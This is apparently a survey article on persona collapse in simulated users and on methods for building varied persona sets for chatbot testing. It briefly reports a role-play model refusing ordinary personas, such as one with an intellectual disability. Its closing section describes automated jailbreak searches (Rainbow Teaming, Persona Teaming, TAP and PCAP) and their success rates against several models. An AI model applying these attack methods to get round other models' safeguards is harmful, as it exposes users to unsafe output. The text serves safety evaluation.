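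Adding personas did little to improve the results. The team drew five subsets at each of several sizes, from 50 to 1,100 personas, and recalculated the three measures. In the human data, coverage rose quickly and leveled off. In the simulated populations, coverage and dimensionality grew slowly and stayed well below the human values, while the Hopkins statistic moved further from 0.5. Xiao and colleagues conclude that collections with a billion personas would not solve the problem. That conclusion extrapolates far beyond the 1,100 personas tested, but the curves give no reason to expect a sudden improvement.

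The models that followed the trait levels most faithfully also exaggerated them. The five models with a fidelity above 0.9 had trait gaps of 7.7 to 13.7. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of people sorted by a trait differ by about 4.1. Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B did not exaggerate by this standard. It is a fairer standard than the differences of 0.1 to 0.5 that the team cites, which are between groups such as men and women, not people sorted by the trait itself. A tester who asks a high-fidelity model for an anxious user is likely to get an extremely anxious one and may never see mild anxiety.

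Training a model for role-play reduced coverage in both cases where the team could compare versions. Coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of it trained on literary characters. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.64 to 0.56 when the team gave it similar training. HER-32B, which started from Qwen3-32B and also received reinforcement learning, reached only 0.38. Turning off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning left its coverage at 0.64.

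### Other tasks, and attributes that vanish

How much a model flattens personas depends on the task. On the moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B used the widest range of answers of all eight models. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on the questionnaire, used the narrowest. All 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. A tester therefore can't choose a simulator for medical conversations based on its results on a personality test.

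A persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's moral answers. This is weaker evidence of collapse than it seems, because the prompt told the persona to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", and people with different politics might also agree about most of the dilemmas when they try to be impartial. The study had no human answers for comparison.

The self-introductions come closest to what a simulated user does in a test, because the model chooses its own words. The team searched them for keywords that state each persona's attributes. On average across the eight models, 89% of the introductions mentioned gender, 86% country, 57% political ideology, 30% age and 23% social class. No model mentioned class in more than 42% of its introductions.

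Keyword matching is crude. It counts "school" as indicating a child's age and "modest" as indicating middle class, so even the low figures may be too high. The figure for gender is probably inflated too, because a man who mentions his brother is counted as stating his own gender. But a persona can also convey class through a job or a neighborhood without using any keywords. Real people seldom state their social class either, and without human introductions for comparison, we can't tell whether 23% is too low.

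The low figures matter for a persona test even if they are realistic, because a target model can only react to an attribute that shows in the conversation in some way. If age appears in 30% of texts and class in 23%, a given pair of age and class can appear in at most 23% of the texts that should contain it, and in about 7% if the two are independent. The attribute table would still have 100% t-way coverage.

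Some of the variation between introductions did not come from the personas. Each model wrote three introductions for each persona, and comparing them separated differences between personas from differences between attempts. For MiniMax-M2-Her, personas accounted for only 17% of the variation in features such as vocabulary and length. For Qwen3-4B, they accounted for 51%, but 13.6% of its introductions began with the same sentence pattern.

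HER-32B sometimes refused to play a persona. It declined one with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotypes, and rejected an accountant partly because high neuroticism and low agreeableness did not seem to suit a stable career in accounting. If a test program skips such refusals without recording them, unusual users drop out of the random sample and go untested.

Xiao and colleagues tested mostly open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and no general-purpose model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the results may not hold for the strongest simulators. They argue that using only US respondents makes their estimates conservative, since a worldwide sample would be harder to cover. But their personas came from several countries, including India and Nigeria, and some of these personas should differ from US respondents even without collapse, which would lower coverage.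 This mismatch has less effect on the comparison of dimensionality and clustering.

### Longer descriptions don't restore the variety

Kambhatla and colleagues tested whether describing personas in more detail helps, using 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly and 100 detailed personas from PersonaHub. They made a short version of each persona by keeping only its first clause, so a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". Two large models then answered every prompt with the detailed and short versions of every persona, and with no persona. To calculate the scores, the team assigned a different persona to each prompt and averaged over 100 random assignments, or three for the homogenization score.

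| Responses | Compression | Grammar | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no persona | 2.77 | 5.73 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, short persona | 2.71 | 5.41 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed persona | 2.71 | 5.38 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
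| DeepSeek-V3, short persona | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, detailed persona | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Adding a persona made DeepSeek-V3's responses more varied on four of the five measures. Llama's results were mixed, and its self-repetition increased. Short and detailed personas scored almost the same with both models. Limiting the length of responses often increased variety more than adding a persona did. Asking Llama for answers about as long as the human ones lowered its compression ratio from 2.77 to 2.57 without any persona.

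These measures mainly count words and patterns, so they can miss differences in content. One prompt described a person whom aliens had given the ability to solve any problem on earth. DeepSeek-V3 proposed ending the waste of fast fashion when it played an academic who studies historical clothing, but promised to submit its findings to peer review when it played just an "academic". The extra detail changed the subject of the answer, although such changes barely affected the scores. Across all prompts, however, the answers from short and detailed personas were also similar in content. Their average cosine similarity was 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction in a model's representation of meaning. Longer prompts tended to produce more similar answers, probably because detailed instructions leave less room for the persona to affect the answer.

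*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that adding attributes can even bring personas closer together. The researchers started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background. For each persona, they recorded the model's internal activations while it answered a fixed set of questions, and calculated the average distance between personas. For an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the distance fell from 14.38 with two attributes to 5.90 with five. Length alone did not explain the drop, since descriptions of the same attributes gave similar distances whether they were 15 tokens (words or word fragments) long or about 2,000.

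The study also included base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants and which Xiao and colleagues did not test. In the base version of the same Qwen model, the distance fell less, from 9.13 to 5.97. But both versions ended at almost the same distance, and the instruction-tuned one lost more only because its personas started further apart. Bhattacharyya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that assistant training makes the collapse worse.

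Distances between activations may not match differences in behavior, so the team also took pairs of human groups that disagreed strongly and measured how far apart the answers were when models played those groups. Across three tasks, the correlation between human disagreement and the separation in the models' answers ranged from −0.37, for GPT-4o rating the look of websites, to 0.30. Testing only pairs with strong disagreement makes a high correlation harder to obtain, but it doesn't explain negative ones. Adding attributes to a table therefore gives a tester more combinations to draw, but it doesn't ensure that the simulated users will differ more. Methods that counter the collapse have to change how personas are selected or played.

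### From similar answers to missed failures

None of these six studies used its personas to test a target model and count failures. Most measured how a model fills in profiles, answers surveys or completes writing tasks. A simulated user in a test, however, must pursue a goal over several turns and react to what the chatbot says. Two personas might give identical answers to all 44 personality statements and still expose different failures, because one asks about a child's dose and the other about warfarin. These studies did not vary context in this way.

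Greater variety could also be useless to a tester. Fifty rewordings of one harmless question would increase a test suite's n-gram diversity without exposing any failure. Replacing one drug name in a message would hardly change any of the scores, but it could make a harmless question dangerous. Finding out whether the measures predict failures requires testing a target model with populations that score high and low on them.

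## Building sets of personas that stay varied

The variety in a set of personas can come from a model prompted to produce diverse personas, from the size of the set, or from population statistics. A tester can also choose a few attributes and spread the personas evenly across them, or use a search program to look for a better way of writing the personas.

### Large collections and census-based collections

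The simplest method is to ask a model for diverse personas, but this produced the stereotyped profiles that Cao and colleagues collected. Making the set larger doesn't help much by itself either. PersonaHub has a billion personas, yet the prompts that models wrote using them were less varied than prompts written by people.

The chipmaker NVIDIA bases its personas on official statistics. *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) introduced the first set, which drew on US census data. By October 2025 the US set had six million personas, according to *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025). The whole collection now has about 53 million from seven countries.

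NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* explains the four steps that produce each persona. The program first draws a score for each Big Five trait from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and converts it to one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". It then draws age, education, occupation, marital status and location together from a statistical model of the population, so that they correlate roughly as they do among real people. Next, a language model adds details such as skills, career goals and hobbies. Finally, it writes nine descriptions of the persona, including one of the persona as a patient.

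Drawing trait scores from a bell curve makes extreme personas rare. "Very high" starts at a score of 65 and "very low" ends at 34, so each label applies to about 7% of personas. If the traits are independent, only about one persona in 200 is both very neurotic and very disagreeable, and a random sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of including none. If the scores were spread evenly from 20 to 80, about one persona in 16 would have both traits.

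Census-based sets are better suited to density matching, but only if their demographics match the population's. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) compared NVIDIA's million Korean records with official statistics on sex, age group and province. The share of every subgroup defined by these three attributes was within 1.81 percentage points of its share in the April 2026 population register, and within 0.56 points of its share in the 2024 census of Korean nationals. NVIDIA did not publish which tables or dates it had used, so users can't tell which comparison is right.

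Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found much larger errors in combinations of attributes. According to NVIDIA's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently of one another. Women make up 29% of the simulated plant and machine operators in Korea, but only 10% of real ones. In the US set, about half of construction laborers are women, compared with about 4% in Census Bureau survey data. By Bae's estimate, 26–29% of Korean men aged 19 to 22 are on active military duty, but only 1.1% of the simulated men aged 19 to 25 are. The errors varied by country, and Bae found no large mismatch between sex and occupation when checking the French set against labor force data.

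Whether such errors matter depends on the goal. A surplus of women on building sites does no harm in a stress test, and may even help by testing an unusual combination more often. The shortage of conscripts is worse, because someone testing a chatbot for young Korean men would rarely draw a conscript persona.

### Quasi-random sampling

A tester who wants unusual people can directly choose where they fall on each trait. For example, a tester could place patients on a square map, with fear increasing from left to right and trust in doctors increasing from bottom to top. If the tester divides the map into 16 equal squares and places 16 patients at random, nearly six squares stay empty on average, while others get two or three patients.

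*Quasi-random sampling* uses a sequence of points designed to avoid such gaps and clumps. The first 16 points of a Sobol sequence, a common choice, put exactly one patient in each square. If the tester divides the map into 16 columns or 16 rows instead, each of those also contains exactly one patient. A regular grid of 16 points would fill the squares equally well, but it would include only four levels of fear and four of trust, compared with 16 of each for the Sobol points. Later points in the sequence fall into the remaining gaps, so the tester can enlarge the set without starting over.

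This even spacing is easy to achieve with two or three attributes. With ten attributes, each divided into four ranges, the map has more than a million cells, too many for any practical set of personas to fill. Covering arrays avoid this problem by guaranteeing coverage only for combinations of a few attributes at a time.

The rule of three assumes independent draws, so it does not apply to the evenly spaced points of a Sobol sequence, which are not independent. A tester who wants both even spacing and independence can place one persona at a random spot within each square, which keeps the guarantee of proportional allocation.

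### How a search rewrote a persona generator

Paglieri and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, combined quasi-random positions with an automated search. The search improves short programs called *Persona Generators* rather than individual personas. Each program takes a description of a situation and a few attributes, and generates a population of personas of any requested size.

It starts with questionnaires, which define the attributes, or axes, that matter in a situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 of them, using four established psychological questionnaires as examples. Most have two or three axes, and all have statements that a persona rates on a five-point scale. One, for elderly people in rural Japan in 2010, has axes for community ties, openness to technology and attachment to tradition. Others concern Viking warriors, the knights of Camelot and conspiracy theories in the United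 States. The team used 30 questionnaires for the search and ten to check the search's progress, and kept ten for a final test.

The generator then works in two stages. In the first, a model chooses each persona's position on every axis and writes a short outline. It works through the whole population one persona at a time, so each outline can take account of earlier ones, and the population's variety depends mainly on this stage. In the second, the model saves time by expanding all the outlines into full descriptions in parallel.

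A model answers the questionnaire as each persona to test how varied the personas are in practice. Its memory resets after every question so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The persona's average answer on each axis determines its position on a map like the one above, and six measures describe how well the population fills that map.

| Measure | What it calculates | Better if |
|---|---|---|
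| Coverage | Share of the map within a set distance of some persona | Higher |
| Convex hull volume | Size of the smallest shape without dents that contains every persona | Higher |
| Average distance | Mean distance between two personas | Higher |
| Minimum distance | Distance between the two closest personas | Higher |
| Dispersion | Radius of the largest empty region | Lower |
| KL divergence | How much the population differs from a quasi-random one | Lower |

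To measure coverage, the program scatters 10,000 random points over the map and counts those within a set distance of a persona. This is the distance at which a quasi-random population of the same size would cover 99% of the points. The measures are useful together because one can reveal a flaw that another misses. For instance, a few extreme personas in the corners would produce a large hull, but they would leave the middle empty and score badly on dispersion.

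AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection, used these scores to rewrite the generator. In each of 500 rounds, a model changed the code of an existing version, the new version wrote 25 personas for each questionnaire in a batch, and the system kept the versions that did best on any of the measures. The system developed ten lines of programs in parallel, and about every 100 rounds it replaced the weakest with copies from the strongest. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to the model that wrote and played the personas, though the finished generator takes little compute to run.

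The search began with three versions of the generator. The first explained each persona through childhood memories, the second wrote outlines in smaller batches, and the third drew quasi-random positions and had a model put them into words. Most of the best generators used quasi-random positions. They also tended to describe the persona in the first person, replace childhood memories with beliefs and everyday rules for making decisions, and include examples of how the persona behaves.

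These preferences are weaker evidence than they look. Two of the six measures compare each population to a quasi-random one, so the scoring favored quasi-random placement. The instructions for changing the code also suggested adding beliefs, decision rules and examples. Paglieri and colleagues do not report how much each change contributed, and they ran the search only once.

### Comparing the personas with real people

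The questionnaire scores are partly circular too. The description of one published persona, a former electrician who lost his job to automation, lists his "threat appraisal" of advanced AI as 0.91. The model playing him then answers a question about whether he feels threatened by it. A high variety score on such a test mainly shows that the model can follow a stated number.

A comparison with people is more informative. The team had 100 personas from each method answer a Big Five questionnaire that played no part in the scoring during the search, and compared them with 1,000 people who had taken the test. The other methods were:

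- *Diversity prompting*, in which Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, rewrote the same two-stage starting program for maximum diversity in a single pass. This is a much stronger competitor than a bare request for diverse personas.
- A random sample from NVIDIA's US personas.
- The unimproved generator based on childhood memories, from a simulation library called Concordia.
- A name with no description at all.

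The table also includes two product tests, which measure the share of known problems that each method's personas raised.

| Method | Within human range | Coverage of people | Meal-plan problems | Relocation problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98% | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Diversity prompting | 100% | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-Personas | 100% | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
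| Concordia generator | 100% | 44.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Name only | 100% | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

A separate group of people, scored in the same way, covered 91.1% of the human answers, so the best generator reached about two-thirds of the coverage that is realistically possible. In repeated resampling, the generator's lead over diversity prompting was 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.0, so the lead is probably real but could be small.

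The comparison with Nemotron-Personas is less fair because the evolved generator writes new personas for whatever axes it receives, whereas NVIDIA's set is fixed. The comparison still shows that personas can match the census without answering like the population.

On the ten test questionnaires, with 100 personas for each, the evolved generator reached 59% coverage and diversity prompting reached 52%. The evolved generator had nearly twice the hull volume, but diversity prompting came closer to a quasi-random distribution. In tests with 25 personas, the evolved generator's coverage fell only slightly when the underlying model was replaced, from 82% to 75% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 81% with Qwen 3.5 27B, so the generator doesn't depend on the quirks of the model for which the search developed it.

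Some evidence also comes from free conversation, where simulated users matter most. After an imaginary crash in which a distracted driver badly damaged their car, some personas from the evolved generator lost their temper. Personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative, so a tester who needed an angry customer would have found few among them. This evidence consists mostly of selected examples, and Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that measures of variety in free text are noisy.

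### Two product tests

In the first product test, the personas reacted to a food-delivery app that charges $140 a week for a meal plan with fixed delivery times. In the second, they reacted to an AI relocation assistant and its standard plan for a move to London. Each method supplied 25 personas per run for ten runs. A judge model extracted the personas' complaints, and the team grouped those from all the methods into one list. Personas from the evolved generator raised problems such as the limited space in a shared fridge, older customers who order by landline, and deposits due before the first salary.

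The percentages in the table are shares of this pooled list. The list leaves out any problem that no method found, so the personas may have found less than 76.9% of all the app's problems. Each score also depends on which other methods were compared, because a problem that only one method finds lengthens the list and lowers every other method's share.

The evolved generator beat diversity prompting by 3.1 percentage points on the meal plan, but each average has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The 5.2-point lead on relocation is clearer, at nearly twice its standard error if the runs are independent. Nemotron-Personas did much worse on relocation, probably because American personas fit a British scenario badly.

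In both tests, personas criticized a written plan, and nobody checked their complaints with real customers. A persona that notices a late salary payment won't necessarily expose dangerous medical advice in a conversation.

### Why better descriptions helped when more personas did not

These gains are consistent with the finding of Xiao and colleagues that adding personas barely reduces collapse, because that study increased the number of personas without changing their construction. In the Big Five comparison, every method supplied 100 personas for the same simulation procedure. Coverage still ranged from 28.1% to 62.9% because the methods placed and described their personas differently.

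The two studies also measured variety differently. Xiao and colleagues compared all 44 questionnaire answers, whereas Paglieri and colleagues compared only the five trait scores. A population can do well on the five trait scores even if its 44 answers vary in only five independent ways, so the evolved generator may have reduced the collapse less than its coverage suggests.

Varied positions alone are not enough, since the randomly drawn personas of Xiao and colleagues still collapsed. Personas based on real people can collapse too, as Özkan (2026) found in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*. Özkan made short character cards based on 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, then had a model play 40 of them at a time and choose between several reactions to a situation. On average, 69% of each group chose the same option. When Özkan instead asked the model directly how a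 population would respond, it assigned only 36% to the most popular option.

That comparison is between two outputs of the same model, so it doesn't show which is closer to reality. A test on a past election compared simulated votes with the real result. The largest party had won 42.6% of the vote, but 88.0% of the simulated individuals chose it.

The personas agreed most when a situation had one sensible answer. This is a problem for safety testing, which often needs users who do something unwise, such as putting off a trip to the hospital. A model playing 40 different patients may have nearly all of them go right away.

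When Özkan added written backstories to the persona descriptions, agreement with the survey fell by 10 to 11 points out of 100 and the answers became even less varied. This fits the search result, in which the best generators replaced childhood memories with beliefs and decision rules. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, had no effect. Temperature varies the answers of a single persona, but the missing variety is between personas.

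### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

*Verbalized sampling* asks a model for several possible answers and a probability for each. If a tester asks for only one answer to what a worried patient would do next, the model tends to give the most typical reaction. When asked for a distribution, it also has to list reactions to which it gives a low probability, and the tester can draw from the list at random.

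Özkan tested this with three families of models. The simulated answers moved 7 to 10 points closer to the real survey responses on a 100-point scale. Their spread rose from 40–56% of the human spread to 126–137%, and a correction that preserved the average brought it down to 111%. Excess variation matters less in a stress test than in an estimate of how common each reaction is.

*Distribution-first simulation* builds on this. It uses only one model call per situation, however many characters there are, to estimate the distribution of answers for the whole population. A separate procedure then assigns each character an answer that suits both the character's profile and the overall distribution.

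A model can produce a realistic total by recalling it from training. The method came close to the official result of the past election, but Özkan attributes this to the model having seen that result in training. Irrelevant prompt changes also shifted the model's answers more than relevant ones did, so its subgroup estimates deserve little trust. The method also chooses from a fixed list of answers, which covers only one step of a conversation.

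Personas that differ widely in their survey answers may also behave alike when they use a tool. In another of Özkan's experiments, 60 simulated travelers booked a flight from Istanbul to Berlin, and 80% took the cheapest option. Income made some difference, with 32% of high-income travelers choosing comfort, compared with 7% of middle-income travelers.

Verbalized sampling also did not remove sameness of style in *Synonymix* (Chen and Kumar, 2026), which had a model write life stories for simulated people. The facts differed from story to story, but fluorescent lamps and kitchen floors kept reappearing, even when Chen and Kumar asked for improbable life stories instead. They did not measure the effect, but it shows why a tester should read some of the messages as well as count the attributes. If every frightened patient writes in the same style, the test doesn't cover how the target model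 responds to frightened patients who write differently.

### Keeping a record of where each attribute came from

When a target model fails with a persona, the tester needs to know which of the persona's attributes were drawn at random and which came from the model that wrote the persona. In *Tag-First* (2025), by Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, a program draws tags, such as age, religion and job, using probabilities that the tester sets. A model then turns the tags into a description, which is discarded unless at least 90% of the tags appear in it or are clearly implied. The tags stay attached to the persona, so the tester can compare failure rates by attribute.

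The record also shows what the writing model adds. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues made 1,000 personas, evenly balanced between men and women. The model used "resilient" 110 times for women and 45 times for men, and "dynamic" 297 times for women and 151 times for men. Random tags had removed the link between gender and occupation, but the wording still differed by gender.

*Animarium*, a simulated population of Italian towns by Degli Esposti (2026), has more detailed documentation, which sorts every attribute by origin. The program draws age, education and citizenship from a distribution that fits census totals. It copies 23 answers about attitudes and health as a block from one real survey respondent, which preserves the way that person's attitudes fit together. Drawing each answer separately would lose those connections. The program also makes up names and biographies, which the documentation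 labels as containing nothing real.

Chen and Kumar keep a similar record in *Synonymix*, which breaks 30 life stories into events and motives, merges those with the same meaning, and assembles new personas by following links between them. Tags record which story each element came from. On average, the largest contribution from any one story was 13%, so the new personas were not slightly altered copies of the originals. A tester could use such tags to check whether a supposedly varied set depends on a few sources.

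### Unusual people and impossible people

Recombining attributes produces both unusual people and absurd ones. NVIDIA warns that drawing attributes independently can produce a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years and lives alone. Chen and Kumar worry about a chronically ill 90-year-old who enjoys tennis. Such a person is odd but possible, and might be well worth including in a medical test.

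Filters can't easily separate contradictory personas from improbable ones. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues have a model discard both contradictory and highly improbable sets of tags, and they don't report how many it removed. Discarding improbable sets works against the purpose of a stress test, because the model's judgments of what is improbable reflect the same stereotypes that random drawing was supposed to avoid. If discards aren't recorded, the tester also no longer knows the probability of drawing each persona and can't reweight the results properly.

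Ratings of realism have a related weakness, because a tester who selects for plausibility will tend to select bland users. In the meal-plan test, the personas with only a name had the most plausible reactions, rated 4.96 out of 5, and raised the fewest problems. Three models judged 93.0%, 97.7% and 99.2% of the evolved generator's personas to be realistic, and the doubtful cases were mild, such as a medical student with the financial skills of a hedge-fund manager. This suggests that the generator rarely produces absurd personas, although no human rated them.

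Age, occupation and marital status restrict one another, so drawing them independently creates many impossible people. But fear, trust and patience can occur in almost any combination. A tester can therefore draw the demographic attributes together from population data and spread the psychological ones evenly, which avoids most of the absurd cases without a filter.

For attributes that do depend on one another, drawing personas from a mixture of two distributions limits how much oversampling unusual people weakens later estimates. Suppose half the personas come from a distribution w(x) that matches the real users, and half from a broad distribution u(x) that makes unusual people common. The probability of drawing a persona is then q(x) = ½w(x) + ½u(x). This is at least half of w(x), so the weight w(x)/q(x) cannot exceed 2. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failure, the upper bound on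 the failure rate for real users is 2 × 0.3%, or 0.6%, however unusual the broad half is. This bound holds only if w(x) matches the real users, and Bae's results for occupation show that even a census-based set may not do so.

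## Red-teaming experiments with personas

A varied set of personas helps a tester only if it exposes failures in the target model. Red-teaming experiments can measure this by sending prompts to the model and counting the harmful responses. In most of these experiments, a second model uses personas to write attacks, so the results concern hostile users rather than people with everyday questions.

### Choosing the kind of attack in advance

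An automated search for attacks tends to settle on a few that work, and human red teamers tend to return to weaknesses they already know. In 2024, two teams addressed this by choosing the kind of attack before anyone wrote it.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells stores the most effective prompt found so far for its combination. In every round, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, and a model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The program then stores whichever prompt produced the more harmful answer in the cell.

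The program picks the cell before the model rewrites a prompt because a model choosing its own cells might neglect entire categories. The same reasoning supports drawing personas from a table. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two small Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search found attacks for nearly every combination on the grid, but the grid has no dimension for who is asking. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor, stores every prompt that passes a quality threshold, so one cell can hold many attacks.

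*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to human red teamers. A program assembled instructions from up to five parameters: the safety rule to break, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the red teamer's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. It filled in most of these at random. Using these instructions, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model, averaging 16 turns each.

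The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the listed groups, except for a few for which the team could not recruit enough participants. Random combinations also let the team test for interactions. Neither race nor gender alone significantly affected how often the model produced hateful or stereotyped content, but some combinations did. The model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of color than about white men, which the team would have missed by varying race and gender separately.

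STAR covered very little outside its parameters. Weidinger and colleagues took samples of conversations, including about 3,200 real ones that users had flagged for bad behavior, and sorted them into 20 clusters by topic. One cluster, on software and image analysis, held 426 of the flagged conversations and none from STAR. Another, on advice and recommendations, held 954 flagged conversations and 52 from STAR. Part of the gap arose because the setup didn't let red teamers upload files.

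Two earlier datasets, whose red teamers had more open instructions, did not match the flagged conversations either. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't give broader coverage than detailed ones. However, they compared existing datasets rather than running a controlled experiment.

STAR also provides rare evidence on whether an attacker's real identity matters. For attacks aimed at a demographic group, members of that group carried out half and outsiders the other half, with no significant difference in success. Identity mattered more for judging, where members of the targeted group found the hate speech rule broken in 50% of the conversations they rated, compared with 41% for outsiders.

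### Adding personas to an automated search

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus and tested the result on GPT-4o. In the 2026 extension, Deng and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. All six date from 2025 or earlier. The search started from the same set of up to 150 harmful HarmBench requests in every condition. GPT-4o rewrote the requests and judged the responses.

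The experiments compared nine conditions. The baseline was RainbowPlus without personas. Four conditions each added one of the hand-written personas: the political strategist, the historical revisionist, the stay-at-home mother or the yoga instructor. Two more added personas that a model generated during the search, either red-teaming experts or ordinary users. The last two used generated personas without RainbowPlus's risk categories and attack styles.

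The generated personas came from the procedure described earlier. A model is told to invent someone who would be good at producing variations of the prompt, and a judge model scores how well that persona suits the prompt, considering its background, behavior, relevant skills and fresh angle. New personas win ties, which keeps the search from settling on one high-scoring persona.

The table gives averages over the six models. Diversity is 1 minus Self-BLEU, which measures how many words the prompts share and can miss differences in meaning.

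| Condition | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| + political strategist | 0.210 | 0.553 |
| + historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| + stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| + yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| + generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| + generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |
| Generated experts only | 0.190 | 0.510 |
| Generated ordinary users only | 0.142 | 0.535 |

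Generated experts gave the best combination of the two measures. They raised the success rate on five of the six models and left it unchanged on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The small gain from generated ordinary users is doubtful because their success rate was higher than the baseline's on three models, equal on one and lower on two.

The historical revisionist persona had the highest success rate and beat the baseline on every model, but by only 0.03 on each Gemini model. In the 2025 paper, this persona had raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 0.11 to 0.28, a reported improvement of 144%. Across six models, the improvement was 68%.

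Fixed personas may also have reduced diversity more than the table suggests. The table lists 0.580 for the historical revisionist, but the published results for the individual models average 0.543. There are similar gaps for the other three hand-written personas.

Both kinds of generated persona reduced diversity relative to the baseline when they replaced RainbowPlus's categories, but increased it when they were used alongside those categories.

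### Which features of a persona matter

Deng and colleagues suggest that stated motives and goals raise the success rate, while everyday circumstances such as age, job and family situation raise diversity. The strategist's description, for example, includes an ideological motive and a wish to shape policy, and the mother's includes two small children and late nights.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the experts' motives from the effect of their other traits. Their descriptions also list skills in persuasion and the selective use of evidence, which could raise success without any motive. Each type had only two hand-written personas, and their results didn't always match. The yoga instructor raised diversity above the baseline, but the mother lowered it. A better test would add or remove the motive in a single persona and keep the rest of the description the same.

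The 2025 paper attributes the success of the historical revisionist, the most successful persona, partly to a theme that RainbowPlus already includes among its attack styles. The persona may therefore have helped mostly by making the search use that effective style more often.

Deng and colleagues also built an interface for writing personas and observed 11 industry practitioners using it. Ten based one of their personas on themselves, including their hobbies and often their profession or culture. When they invented someone else, they focused on expertise and were more willing to push toward harmful content. Hand-written personas thus tend to resemble their authors, a bias that random sampling is meant to avoid.

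All the participants said the prompts written from their personas went in directions they would not have thought of. One noted that most of these prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group and not like a member of it.

Participants who edited the resulting prompts more often had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). The second correlation may only reflect limited time, since people who wrote more personas had less time left for editing. Everyone also used the persona tool last, after practicing by hand and with fixed categories, so the study can't show that personas made anyone a better red teamer.

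### Personas or simply more attempts

A search with several personas usually makes more attempts than a search without them, and more attempts find more failures even without personas. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (PCAP) reports the number of queries, so readers can examine this effect.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (PCAP; Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) builds on Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, a judge model scores the target's responses from 1 to 10, and the ten best prompts go on to the next round. The search stops at the first score of 10 or after ten rounds. PCAP runs six such searches in parallel, each with its own persona and a harmful goal rewritten to suit it. It also randomly assigns each persona two of 12 strategies.

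The experiments targeted GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, with 50 harmful goals. Five models were each used as the attacker. In each cell, the first number is for TAP and the second is for PCAP. The last column is the number of successful prompts per goal divided by the number of queries per goal.

| Attacker model | Goals achieved | Queries per goal | Successful prompts per query |
|---|---|---|---|
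| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% → 97.3% | 56 → 90 | 0.013 → 0.033 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% → 98.7% | 37 → 169 | 0.028 → 0.012 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% → 98.0% | 69 → 136 | 0.006 → 0.018 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% → 100% | 30 → 88 | 0.042 → 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% → 99.3% | 53 → 99 | 0.015 → 0.025 |

The yield per query rose for four of the five attackers, more than doubling for Llama but increasing only slightly for Kimi. It fell by more than half for Granite 3.3 8B. PCAP's advantage therefore doesn't come only from making more queries, except with Granite, where a tester who wants many successful prompts would do better to run TAP several times.

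The first column exaggerates PCAP's advantage, because PCAP runs six searches per goal and TAP runs only one. A fairer comparison would restart TAP after every failure. If each restart has the same chance of success as the first run, the expected number of queries is TAP's average per run, multiplied by the desired success rate and divided by TAP's own success rate. To match PCAP's 97.3% success rate with Llama, TAP would need 56.24 × 0.973 / 0.577, or about 95 queries, compared with 90 for PCAP.

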